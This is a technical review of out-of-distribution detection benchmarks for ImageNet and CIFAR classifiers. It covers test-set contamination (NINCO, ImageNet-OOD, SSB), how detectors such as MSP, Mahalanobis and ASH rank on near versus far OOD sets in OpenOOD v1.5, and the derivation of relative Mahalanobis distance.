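The usual metrics penalise a detector for giving a low score to a misclassified ID image, although a user would probably want the warning. Averly and Chao (2023) argue in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* that what a detector should reject depends on the classifier $f$. Under their rule, the detector should accept an image $x$ with true class $y$ if $f(x) = y$ and reject it otherwise. For example, it should accept a blurred photo of a dog if one classifier still recognises the dog, but reject the same photo if another classifier labels it a cat.

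The argument applies only to ID images and to known classes with a changed appearance, so it doesn't support giving each model its own test of new classes. (Averly and Chao call the changed-appearance images C-OOD, for covariate shift, which is unrelated to Galil and colleagues' C-OOD.) An image of a new class has no correct label among the classifier's outputs, so every model should reject it. Averly and Chao's rule keeps SSB's foreign classes the same but changes which ID images a detector has to accept. It sets the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID images, rather than 95% of all ID images.

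Their results for an ordinary ResNet-50 on SSB show how much this matters. The table gives the percentage of OOD images wrongly accepted, so lower is better. GradNorm is a score based on the size of the gradients in the last layer.

| Detector | Easy, all ID | Hard, all ID | Easy, correct ID only | Hard, correct ID only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.6 | 84.53 | 50.8 | 65.2 |
| MaxLogit | 69.0 | 83.76 | 50.0 | 69.4 |
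| Energy | 69.2 | 83.87 | 53.4 | 72.3 |
| ViM | 76.2 | 83.92 | 63.3 | 72.4 |
| GradNorm | 69.8 | 80.06 | 66.3 | 76.5 |

On the Hard split, GradNorm is the best of the five detectors and MSP the worst with the usual threshold, but the other threshold reverses their places. For this classifier, the choice of which ID images to accept changed the order of the detectors more than the distance of the OOD classes did. The Spearman correlation between the two Hard columns is −0.6, whereas the correlation between Easy and Hard is 0.6 with the usual threshold and 0.9 with the other. MSP gives misclassified ID images low scores, so a threshold that accepts most of them also accepts many OOD images. GradNorm hardly distinguishes right from wrong labels and improves much less when the misclassified images no longer count.

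## NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, which check what the test images contain

AUROC on SSB or C-OOD treats every accepted image from an OOD class as an error, even if the image also shows an object from an ID class. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) measured how often test images contain such objects. They took twelve test sets commonly used with ImageNet-1K classifiers and searched 400 random images per set for objects from the 1,000 ID classes, including objects in the background. They ignored images they couldn't decide about, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample.

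| Test set | Contents | Images with ID objects (%) | Ceiling on AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 scene classes from Places365 | 59.5 | 70.3 |
| Species | 1,316 species missing from ImageNet-21K | 57.0 | 71.5 |
| SSB Easy | Distant ImageNet-21K classes | 53.4 | 73.3 |
| SSB Hard | Close ImageNet-21K classes | 41.6 | 79.2 |
| C-OOD | ImageNet-21K classes after filtering | 38.2 | 80.9 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 1,000 random ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1 | 84.0 |
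| 360 classes | Classes from an older ImageNet challenge | 26.9 | 86.6 |
| Textures | 47 surface patterns | 25.6 | 87.2 |
| ImageNet-O | Images that fooled a ResNet-50 | 20.2 | 89.9 |
| Textures43 | Textures without four overlapping patterns | 20.0 | 90.0 |
| OpenImage-O | Photographs that human labellers judged OOD | 4.9 | 97.6 |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5 | 98.8 |

The last column is the score a perfect detector would get under an assumption explained below. With 400 images, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about five percentage points either way.

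Some contamination follows from the class labels, which Bitterwolf and colleagues call categorical contamination. For example, Places contains hayfields and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay", and the fungi in Species largely coincide with the ID class "mushroom". Incidental contamination depends on the photograph. A picture of a table knife often includes a plate, and the stripes in Textures often belong to a zebra. Filtering by class name can't catch these incidental cases, which helps explain why C-OOD's contamination rate is 38% although its designers removed the ancestors and descendants of ID classes.

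SSB's Easy split is more contaminated than its Hard split, even though its classes were chosen to be far from the ID classes. This is probably because SSB sums tree distances, which pushes more specific classes towards the Easy end, including subclasses of ID classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found such a subclass in SSB, the rainbow lorikeet, whose parent "lorikeet" is an ID class.

### What contamination does to a score

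Let $c$ be the share of test images that contain ID objects. Let $A$ be the detector's AUROC on the truly foreign images and $B$ its AUROC on the contaminated ones. A random "OOD" image is contaminated with probability $c$, so

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)A + cB$$

If the detector scores contaminated images like other ID images, it ranks them above a random ID image half the time, and $B = 0.5$:

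$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)A + 0.5c$$

With $c = 0.6$, a perfect detector ($A = 1$) scores $0.4 + 0.3$, or 70%. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the detector also accepts about 57% of the test set, which the benchmark counts as errors.

If $B$ is 0.5 for every detector, contamination multiplies the gaps between detectors by $1-c$ but doesn't change their order. The order can change when $B$ differs between detectors. Suppose a strong detector has $A = 0.95$ and $B = 0.5$, while a weak one has $A = 0.85$ and often fails to recognise known objects, so its $B$ is 0.75. At $c = 0.6$, the strong detector scores 68% and the weak one 79%.

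Bitterwolf and colleagues show real images of this kind. One, labelled as a flying fox, has oranges in the background. A Vision Transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, and the benchmark counted this as a mistake. A ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a correct rejection.

Removing the contaminated images and testing again with a ViT lowered the FPR@95 on Species by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 for Mahalanobis. On Places, the drops were 19.6 and 26.3 points. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent errors on Species were images that contained an ID object.

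However, real detectors don't quite satisfy $B = 0.5$. In tests by Vaze and colleagues, MaxLogit's AUROC on SSB Easy was 78.7%, too far above the ceiling of 73.3% for sampling error to explain. MaxLogit must have ranked many images with known objects as more OOD than ordinary ID images, as one would expect if the known object is, for example, a plate at the edge of the frame.

### How NINCO was made and what it changed

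NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose classes that were varied, difficult and truly out-of-distribution, without measuring their distance from the ID classes. Of the 64 classes, 35 came from the Species dataset, and the rest came from food, scene and object collections, ImageNet-21K and websites such as Flickr.

They read each ID label as broadly as its wording allows. One ImageNet class is labelled both "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus". The Latin name covers only the Bornean species, but the English word also covers the Sumatran one, so they did not accept Sumatran orangutans as OOD. They then inspected every image themselves, with a ViT's top five predictions displayed to remind them of the ID classes. They discarded images that contained even part of an ID object, doubtful cases, and images that didn't show the foreign object.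 Displaying the predictions could slightly favour detectors built on ViTs, because people are more likely to notice and remove ID objects that the ViT predicted.

The table gives the FPR@95 in percent, averaged over the 64 classes, with ID as the positive class. Lower is better. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. Relative Mahalanobis takes the distance to the nearest class and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all training images. ViM supplements the logits with a measure of how far an image's features lie outside the main directions of variation in the training features.

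| Detector | ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | ViT, ImageNet-1K only | ConvNeXt, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.9 | 69.5 | 47.2 | 72.4 |
| MaxLogit | 37.8 | 67.7 | 41.1 | 74.3 |
| Energy | 36.9 | 68.1 | 43.3 | 77.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 27.5 | 60.0 | 49.6 | 85.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 31.2 | 57.1 | 42.4 | 69.5 |
| ViM | 32.6 | 69.4 | 41.5 | 78.6 |
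| $k$-th nearest neighbour | 62.7 | 73.6 | 51.8 | 77.9 |

Mahalanobis is the best of these seven detectors on the pretrained ViT and the worst on the ResNet-50. The Spearman correlation between those two columns is −0.3, even though both models were tested on the same foreign images.

The ranking of detectors on a single network also differed between NINCO and the older, contaminated test sets. For the pretrained ViT, ViM was the best detector on the older sets and relative Mahalanobis was sixth, while on NINCO Mahalanobis came first and relative Mahalanobis second. With MSP as the detector, ViTs pretrained with CLIP were the best networks on the older sets, but the pretrained ConvNeXt did better than them on NINCO.

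NINCO differs from the older sets in its classes as well as its cleanliness, so this comparison alone can't show that contamination caused the change. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore also released the 2,715 clean images from their samples of eleven older sets. Results varied between those sets, but the overall conclusions resembled those from NINCO, which suggests that cleaning caused at least part of the change.

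Here too, the better detector depends on the metric. For DeiT3, another pretrained ViT, MaxLogit had a better FPR@95 than MSP (56.0% against 61.8%) but a worse AUROC (77.7% against 81.1%).

Difficulty varied widely between NINCO classes. The pretrained ViT with Mahalanobis accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, a species that classifiers often misclassify as sea lions. It also accepted 91% of cat-faced spiders, 84% of donuts, which resemble the ID class "bagel", and 73% of chicken quesadillas, which resemble "burrito". These classes are close to ID classes in both meaning and appearance. However, a ViT trained to classify ImageNet-21K could distinguish the fur seals from sea lions, labelling 92% of them as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions.

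This again raises the worry about pretraining that Fort and colleagues' CIFAR results left open, since ImageNet-21K includes some of NINCO's "unknown" classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K with those that don't, and found that pretraining did not help substantially more on the overlapping classes. They warn that some networks without pretraining also gave quite different results on the two groups, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. It is still more direct evidence than the CIFAR comparisons.

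Some detectors that did well on natural photographs failed on trivial inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 synthetic image sets, which they call unit-tests. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. On the pretrained ConvNeXt, ViM and Mahalanobis accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while MSP rejected all of them. A covered or broken camera can produce such images, so for some users these results matter more than the results on fur seals.

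### A high score on a contaminated test

*ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) reports a semantic overlap of almost 60% between Places and ImageNet. With that much overlap, a perfect detector that recognises every known object should score about 70% on Places, but six detectors in the paper score between 90% and 92%.

All six detectors use CLIP, which turns an image into a vector $h$ and a class name into a vector $z$ that it can compare with $h$. ClusterMine doesn't need the names of the ID classes. It groups the ID training images into 4,000 clusters, matches each image to one of about 79,000 WordNet nouns and adjectives, and lets each cluster vote for a name. The winning names form the positive set $P$ and all other words the negative set $N$. With temperature $\tau$, the score is

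$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{z \in P} e^{h\cdot z/\tau}}{\sum_{z \in P} e^{h\cdot z/\tau} + \sum_{z \in N} e^{h\cdot z/\tau}}$$

The score is high when the image matches the positive names better than the negative ones. PosMine, a simpler version, skips the clusters and keeps every name that enough training images match. MCM uses only the ID class names and takes the largest softmax probability over them. PLP trains a linear classifier on labels that CLIP assigned. NegLabel adds negative words that are as unlike the ID class names as possible.

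| Detector | AUROC on Places | AUROC on NINCOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 92.32 | 92.50 |
| PLP | 92.15 | 94.72 |
| PosMine | 92.08 | 95.58 |
| ClusterMine | 91.41 | 95.86 |
| NegLabel, 40,000 negative words | 90.39 | 94.53 |
| NegLabel, 10,000 negative words | 90.08 | 93.07 |

Adaloglou and colleagues describe NINCOv2 as images hand-picked from existing OOD sets, with almost no semantic overlap. This description fits the 2,715 clean images that Bitterwolf and colleagues released, but Adaloglou and colleagues give no further detail.

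Bitterwolf and colleagues got the 60% figure by inspecting 400 images. It is the share of photographs that contain an ID object anywhere, even just a strip of beach in a picture of an ocean, so "semantic overlap" is a misleading name for it.

The general formula shows how far the detectors are from treating such images as familiar. Even if MCM separated the truly foreign images perfectly, a measured 92.32% with $c = 0.595$ requires

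$$B \ge \frac{0.9232 - 0.405}{0.595} \approx 0.87$$

MCM scores an image containing an object from a known class as more out-of-distribution than a random ImageNet image at least 87% of the time. The scores could reflect differences between the datasets, or between scenes and close-ups, regardless of class. They could also reflect the images' content, since an object in the background contributes little to CLIP's vector for the whole image.

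Scoring the contaminated and clean Places images separately would help to decide between these explanations, because a detector that recognised only the source would score both groups alike. Bitterwolf and colleagues' published figures allow a rough version of this test for their ViT. Removing the contaminated 59.5% of the images lowered Mahalanobis's error rate by 26.3 points, which implies that it had accepted those images about 44 points more often than the clean ones, so it did respond to known objects. It is still unclear whether the CLIP detectors do too.

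MCM is the best of the six on Places and the worst on NINCOv2, and the Spearman correlation between the two columns is −0.1. Adaloglou and colleagues treat Places as a deliberately bad benchmark, on which a high score can mean that a detector rejects known objects. MCM's drop from first to last fits that interpretation. However, the scores on Places span only 2.2 points, and the correlation rises to 0.6 without MCM.

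### How ImageNet-OOD was made

Clean images from another source bring back the problem of covariate shift. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, make this objection to NINCO and OpenImage-O. Their own set takes all its images from ImageNet-21K, which shares its collection process with ImageNet-1K, and they removed ambiguous classes in several steps:

1. They removed the ID classes with all their ancestors and descendants in WordNet.
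2. They removed everything under "organism", because WordNet's links between living things are unreliable. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but is not an ancestor of "cattle".
3. They removed classes that might count as known because the classifier had learned broader categories than its labels. To find them, they widened each ID class to the most general category that still keeps it apart from the others.
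4. They compared the remaining classes with the ID classes by eye. Violas went because they look like violins, and "aqualung" went because nearly all its pictures show scuba divers.

Checking all 5,074 candidates against 1,000 ID classes would have taken about five million comparisons, so Yang and colleagues considered only "sister" classes, which share a direct parent with an ID class, as coffee maker does with microwave. This left 13,831 pairs. After about 20 hours of selection and a six-hour review of individual images, the set had 31,807 images in 637 classes.

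The sister rule makes the classes close in WordNet, although the researchers adopted it to save time. But removing organisms leaves ImageNet-1K's many animal classes without close relatives in ImageNet-OOD, so a detector could accept anything that looks like an animal without penalty. More than half of NINCO's classes come from Species, so it covers much of what ImageNet-OOD leaves out. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for example, describes both as test sets.

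### How much newer detectors gain over MSP

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks and averaged the results. The table gives AUROC in percent, with the difference from MSP in brackets. Max-Cosine uses the angle between the features and each class's weights, and ASH-B prunes and simplifies the activations.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 |
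| ASH-B | 90.1 (+5.5) | 79.5 (−0.3) |
| ViM | 88.9 (+4.3) | 79.8 (0.0) |
| MaxLogit | 87.9 (+3.3) | 80.5 (+0.7) |
| Energy | 87.6 (+3.0) | 79.9 (+0.1) |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 (+1.2) | 80.7 (+0.9) |
| ReAct | 82.7 (−1.9) | 63.4 (−16.4) |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 (−8.6) | 64.8 (−15.0) |
| $k$-th nearest neighbour | 76.0 (−8.6) | 59.3 (−20.5) |

The paper's text puts the largest gain on ImageNet-OOD at 0.7 points, but its table lists 0.9 for Max-Cosine. Either way, the advantage of the newer detectors almost disappears. ASH-B drops from first to sixth, but the top six are within 1.2 points of one another, so their order means little.

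Even MaxLogit's remaining gain over MSP is of doubtful value, because it comes only from misclassified ID images, which a user would often prefer to have flagged. MaxLogit separates these from OOD images better than MSP does (61.8% against 54.7%), but it is slightly worse at separating correctly classified ID images from OOD images (86.3% against 86.9%).

The two test sets differ in both source and classes, and ImageNet-OOD's classes may well be closer in meaning to the ID classes. Either difference could explain the loss of the gains. To separate semantic from covariate shift, Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-R, which has paintings, toys and other renditions of ID classes. They measured how far each image in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD is from its nearest ImageNet image, using features from a network trained without labels on a different photo collection. They then divided each dataset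 into 100 groups by this distance and fitted a line relating distance to AUROC.

At equal visual distance, energy, ViM and ReAct flagged the renditions of known classes more readily than the photographs of new ones. For energy, the intercepts of the two lines were about 0.86 and 0.77, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. MSP showed no significant difference. This compares the two kinds of shift fairly directly, though the result depends on how well that one network's features capture appearance.

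A second experiment treats altered images of known classes as ID and asks the detector to rank them above ImageNet-OOD. With sketches as ID, MSP got 46.4% and ViM 31.8%, so both usually rated a sketch of a known object as more foreign than a photograph of an unknown one. Classifiers often mislabel sketches, which makes some of these rejections sensible. But many were not. Yang and colleagues set the threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD and counted how many correctly classified images went with it:

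| Detector | Ordinary ImageNet images lost (%) | Corrupted images lost (%) | Renditions lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0 | 53.6 | 41.9 |
| Energy | 19.3 | 67.4 | 61.2 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 85.3 | 68.8 |

The ImageNet-OOD paper also tests the detectors on networks with random weights, which have learned no classes and should score 50% on everything. The detectors flagged blurred images as out-of-distribution and noisy ones as in-distribution, but scored about 50% on ImageNet-OOD. This suggests that simple image statistics can't separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, although they could separate CIFAR-10 from several of its old test sets.

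The meaning of the classes still affects detection when source differences are reduced. NegLabel allows a nearly controlled comparison, because one can vary how close its negative words are to the ID classes while keeping CLIP and the test images fixed. In Adaloglou and colleagues' results, the version with the 10,000 most dissimilar words scored 99.40% on iNaturalist plants but 82.72% on ImageNet-OOD. Adding closer words, for a total of 40,000, raised the ImageNet-OOD score to 88.40% and lowered the plant score to 98.64%. The list also became longer, but the pattern suggests that the shorter list lacked words for OOD classes close to the ID classes.

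### Generated images that separate looks from meaning

In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) report results suggesting that the order does not change often. They used generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images resembling a training set, to make two kinds of test image. "Near OoD" images look like the training data but differ in meaning, while "Shifted" images look different but keep their class.

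They measured likeness by comparing the features of two images in several layers of a pretrained network. For meaning, they used the disagreement among $T$ classifiers. With $p_t$ for the softmax output of classifier $t$ and $H$ for entropy, it is

$$\text{MI}(x) \approx H\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(x)\right] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H[p_t(x)]$$

Disagreement is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, if one classifier is certain of "cat" and another of "truck", and 0 if both split their probability evenly between the two. The generator for Near OoD images is rewarded for high disagreement and close likeness. Mukhoti and colleagues kept images in a middle range of disagreement, 0.4 to 0.8 for ImageNet.

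The resulting images are patches of familiar objects in an odd arrangement, and people can't recognise anything in them. They show neither a known class nor a new one, so they test something different from images of a new class, such as a fur seal or a viola.

The generated images were harder than conventional test sets, and the order of the networks held. With softmax entropy as the score, four ViTs trained on ImageNet had these AUROCs in percent:

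| Network | ImageNet-O | Generated Near OoD |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 | 91.36 | 84.70 |
| ViT-L-32 | 90.51 | 81.65 |
| ViT-B-16 | 89.15 | 80.63 |
| ViT-B-32 | 84.94 | 76.98 |

Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that one might not need a real OOD dataset at all. Their CIFAR results are less uniform. For six architectures, each an ensemble of five networks, the published scores give these Spearman correlations with the generated test:

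| Training set | SVHN | The other CIFAR dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The networks ranked in much the same order on the generated images as on the near test, but that order matched the far test less closely, especially for CIFAR-10. The classifiers whose disagreement shaped the CIFAR images used the same six architectures, which may have affected how hard those images were for each architecture.

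These tables compare networks under a fixed score, while the NINCO and ImageNet-OOD results mostly compare scores on a fixed network, so the two sets of results can both be true. Galil and colleagues found a similar contrast between networks and detectors using their severity levels. The Shifted images don't resolve the question, because Mukhoti and colleagues used them to compare confidence with accuracy and did not test whether detectors wrongly flag them.

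## OpenOOD v1.5 and the ranking of nineteen detectors

The NINCO and ImageNet-OOD studies each tested seven to nine detectors, on networks of their own choosing. OpenOOD v1.5 applies almost 40 methods to the same images and, wherever possible, the same classifiers. Its results therefore form the largest table for checking whether near and far tests rank detectors alike. Zhang and colleagues built it after they found no consistent pattern in the test sets of more than 100 recent papers. It has had an online leaderboard since June 2023, according to OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023).

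### Four benchmarks with fixed data

| ID dataset | Classifier | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, three runs | CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, three runs | CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18, three runs | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist plants, Textures, OpenImage-O |
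| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50, one run | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist plants, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K, small enough for Zhang and colleagues to train on it repeatedly. For ImageNet-1K they used a pretrained network, so those results have no error bars.

Many detectors have settings to tune, and earlier researchers often tuned them on the test images. OpenOOD v1.5 provides separate validation images for this. The out-of-distribution ones are 1,000 Tiny-ImageNet images for the two CIFAR benchmarks, from 20 classes that don't appear in the test, and 1,763 OpenImage-O images for the two ImageNet benchmarks. This is much better than tuning on the test set, but these images come from a near set for CIFAR and a far set for ImageNet. A detector with many settings may therefore have a small advantage on far images in the ImageNet results, though nobody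 seems to have measured how large it is.

### What "near" means for ImageNet

For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues sorted the out-of-distribution datasets into near and far by content. The near datasets show objects, as CIFAR does, while the far ones show digits, textures and scenes, and also differ from CIFAR in their low-level statistics. For ImageNet, they considered the 1,000 classes too diverse to sort datasets this way, so they classified each dataset by how well detectors performed on it, calling the hard ones near and the easy ones far.

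On ImageNet, "near-OOD is harder than far-OOD" is partly true by definition. The averages had to come out that way, and although a single detector could still have broken the pattern, none of the nineteen in the main table did. The result can't show that closeness in meaning makes detection harder, because the sets weren't sorted by meaning. Later papers tend to miss this distinction. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, describes the near and far groups as indicating semantic distance for every ID dataset in OpenOOD.

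The line between the groups is also thin in places. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), which proposes an addition to existing detectors, lists the results of MSP on each set with a ResNet-50:

| Foreign set | Group | AUROC (%) | FPR@95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 72.09 | 74.48 |
| NINCO | Near | 79.95 | 56.76 |
| Textures | Far | 82.43 | 60.88 |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 84.86 | 50.13 |
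| iNaturalist plants | Far | 88.41 | 43.34 |

NINCO, a near set, is closer in AUROC to Textures, a far set, than to SSB-hard, the other near set. Textures is harder than NINCO by FPR@95, so if Zhang and colleagues had sorted the sets by MSP's results on that metric, they would have classed Textures as near and NINCO as far.

The groups also differ in image source and contamination. SSB-hard comes from ImageNet-21K, the same source as the ID set, while none of the far sets shares that source. Zhang and colleagues wanted at least one such set in every near group to keep covariate shift low. By Bitterwolf and colleagues' count, SSB-hard is also the most contaminated of the five sets. At the rates they measured, if NINCO is clean and detectors treat contaminated images like ordinary ID images, contamination lowers a perfect detector's average by about 10 points on the near group and about 5 on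 the far group. It could therefore explain up to 5 points of the gap between the groups. The actual gap is 9 points for MSP and almost 18 for ASH, which leaves a large part to other causes.

### The two rankings

The table lists the published AUROC in percent for ImageNet-1K with the ResNet-50. The ranks in brackets are calculated from these scores. Temperature scaling is MSP with a temperature chosen to make confidence match accuracy.

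| Detector | What it uses | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | Logits after pruning the activations | 78.17 (1) | 95.74 (1) |
| ReAct | Logits after clipping large activations | 77.38 (2) | 93.67 (2) |
| Temperature scaling | Softmax | 77.14 (3) | 87.56 (13) |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Features | 76.99 (4) | 86.38 (14) |
| KL matching | Softmax, compared with each class's typical output | 76.64 (5) | 87.60 (12) |
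| MaxLogit | Logits | 76.46 (6) | 89.57 (8) |
| MSP | Softmax | 76.02 (7) | 85.23 (15) |
| Energy | Logits | 75.89 (8) | 89.47 (9=) |
| OpenMax | Logits, adjusted for distance to class averages | 74.77 (9) | 89.26 (11) |
| ODIN | Softmax after a pixel shift | 74.75 (10) | 89.47 (9=) |
| SHE | Features, compared with one template per class | 73.78 (11) | 90.92 (5) |
| DICE | Logits after thinning out the last layer's weights | 73.07 (12) | 90.95 (4) |
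| GradNorm | Gradients in the last layer | 72.96 (13) | 90.25 (6) |
| ViM | Features and logits | 72.08 (14) | 92.68 (3) |
| $k$-th nearest neighbour | Features | 71.10 (15) | 90.18 (7) |
| Gram | Statistics from many layers | 61.70 (16) | 79.71 (16) |
| Mahalanobis | Features | 55.44 (17) | 74.25 (17) |
| RankFeat | Logits after altering the feature matrix | 50.99 (18) | 53.93 (19) |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | Features | 49.67 (19) | 67.52 (18) |

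The squared rank differences sum to 659.5, so the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 659.5}{19 \times 360} \approx 0.42$$

Four detectors have a near AUROC below 62% and are also the worst four on far sets. They raise the correlation between near and far results, but that is little help in choosing among good detectors. Over the 15 detectors with a near AUROC above 70%, the correlation is −0.17. ASH and ReAct lead both rankings, and without them the correlation over the remaining 13 is −0.81. Leaving out those two is a choice based on the results, so this last figure should count for less than the correlations over all 19 detectors and over the 15. It still describes the table well, because the top two and bottom four detectors are the same in both rankings, while the order of the 13 in between is nearly reversed.

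Small score gaps account for some of the changes in rank between the near and far sets. Ranks 3 to 8 on the near sets span only 1.25 points, and ranks 6 to 11 on the far sets span only one. On ImageNet-200, the standard deviation of the near score over three runs was 0.25 points or less for most of the nineteen detectors, but almost one point for ReAct. If the ImageNet-1K scores vary about as much, many neighbouring ranks are interchangeable. The largest changes are well beyond this variation. ViM scores 5.1 points below temperature scaling on the near sets and 5.1 points above it on the far sets.

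Zhang and colleagues describe near-OOD AUROC as roughly proportional to far-OOD AUROC, and expect an improvement on one group to help on the other. The Pearson correlation is 0.90 over all nineteen detectors but −0.08 over the best 15, so the trend comes entirely from the four weakest. Of the 18 detectors other than MSP, 14 beat it on the far sets but only six on the near sets, which fits their observation that progress on near-OOD has been slower.

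The same calculation for the other ID datasets gives a mixed picture:

| ID dataset | How near and far were assigned | Correlation, all 19 | Correlation, near AUROC above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Content | 0.94 | 0.91 (16 detectors) |
| CIFAR-100 | Content | 0.59 | 0.19 (15) |
| ImageNet-200 | Difficulty | 0.57 | 0.14 (15) |
| ImageNet-1K | Difficulty | 0.42 | −0.17 (15) |

Near and far tests rank the detectors almost identically when CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset, but not when CIFAR-100 is. The far sets are the same in both cases, both near groups include Tiny-ImageNet, and the two CIFAR datasets are equally close in meaning whichever one is ID, so something else must contribute to the difference. It may be classifier accuracy, which is 95% for CIFAR-10 and 77% for CIFAR-100, but two datasets are too few to tell.

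Changing the ID dataset can alter the detector ranking more than moving from near-OOD to far-OOD data does. The near-OOD rankings for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K correlate at 0.28. ASH ranks 16th of 19 on CIFAR-10 and first on ImageNet-1K, while the nearest-neighbour detector drops from first to 15th. ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K use the same OOD images, and their near-OOD rankings correlate at 0.83 even though the networks differ.

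### Near sets that turned out easier

On CIFAR-100, the near and far labels do follow content, but they don't predict difficulty for many detectors. MSP has an AUROC of 80.27% on the near sets and 77.76% on the far sets, with standard deviations below half a point over three runs. Nine of the twenty post-hoc detectors in OpenOOD's CIFAR-100 results score higher on near than on far. (The twentieth, OpenGAN, has no ImageNet-1K result.) The difference is clear for MSP and temperature scaling but too small to mean much for ReAct and KL matching.

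Eight of the nine compute their scores from logits, softmax outputs or gradients of the softmax, and the ninth is SHE. The nearest-neighbour detector, ViM and both versions of Mahalanobis do better on the far sets, as expected from the labels. Digits and textures probably produce unusual features that the last layer still turns into a confident prediction. If so, "far" is a poor description of those images for detectors that rely on the last layer's output.

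The largest inversion belongs to outlier exposure, a training method that shows the classifier foreign images during training. For a labelled ID image $x$ of class $y$ and a foreign image $x'$, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(x) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i(x')$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the network assigns equal probability to all $N$ classes, so the network learns to make low-confidence predictions on images like $x'$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, outlier exposure scored 88.30% on the near sets and 81.41% on the far sets, which is 8.0 and 3.7 points higher than MSP on an ordinary classifier.

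Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training outliers. These come from the 597 ImageNet classes left after they excluded those in Tiny-ImageNet and used WordNet to remove those related to CIFAR. The test classes in Tiny-ImageNet, one of the two near sets, are therefore new to the detector, but the photographs come from the same source as the outliers. The detector was thus trained on images that look very much like half of the near test. An average of 88% doesn't show where the gain came from. The detector could have scored about 88% on both near sets, or almost 100% on Tiny-ImageNet and 77% on CIFAR-10, which would be no meaningful improvement on CIFAR-10.

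The explanation is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it by changing the outliers. Resemblance can't be enough for a high score, because MixOE, which blends the same outliers with ID images, scored only 80.95% on the near sets. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure with the other 800 ImageNet classes as outliers raised the near score by 1.5 points and lowered the far score by 1.1.

### Subtracting the background from Mahalanobis distance

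Relative Mahalanobis distance ranks fourth on the near sets and the plain version 17th. The only difference is one subtraction, which Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed for semantically similar foreign classes. Let $M_c(x)$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance from an image's features $h(x)$ to the average $\mu_c$ of class $c$. Fit one more Gaussian to all training images together, ignoring their labels, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

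$$M_0(x) = (h(x)-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_0)$$

The score is then

$$S_{\text{RMD}}(x) = -\min_c\,\big[M_c(x) - M_0(x)\big]$$

The formula follows from comparing two explanations of the image. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is minus half the squared distance plus a constant, so with $p_c$ for the density of class $c$ and $p_0$ for the density of all images,

$$\log p_c(x) - \log p_0(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[M_c(x) - M_0(x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

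The constant is the same for every class and image because all classes share one covariance matrix. Ranking images by $S_{\text{RMD}}$ therefore ranks them by how much better the best class fits them than the whole training set does. Plain Mahalanobis distance measures only how well the best class fits them.

To see why this helps, split the plain distance into separate directions in feature space. If $\ell_d$ is the image's displacement from the class average along direction $d$ and $\lambda_d$ the variance along it,

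$$M_c(x) = \sum_d \frac{\ell_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

Suppose 500 directions have nothing to do with class. For any image, known or foreign, each adds about 1 to the sum with a variance of about 2, so together they add 500 on average with a standard deviation of about 32. If a foreign image lies five standard deviations off in one informative direction, that direction adds only 25, which is less than the standard deviation of the sum over the other 500. In those 500 directions, the class average and the overall average nearly coincide, so $M_0$ contains almost the same 500 terms for the same image. Subtracting $M_0$ removes them and leaves the 25 largely intact.

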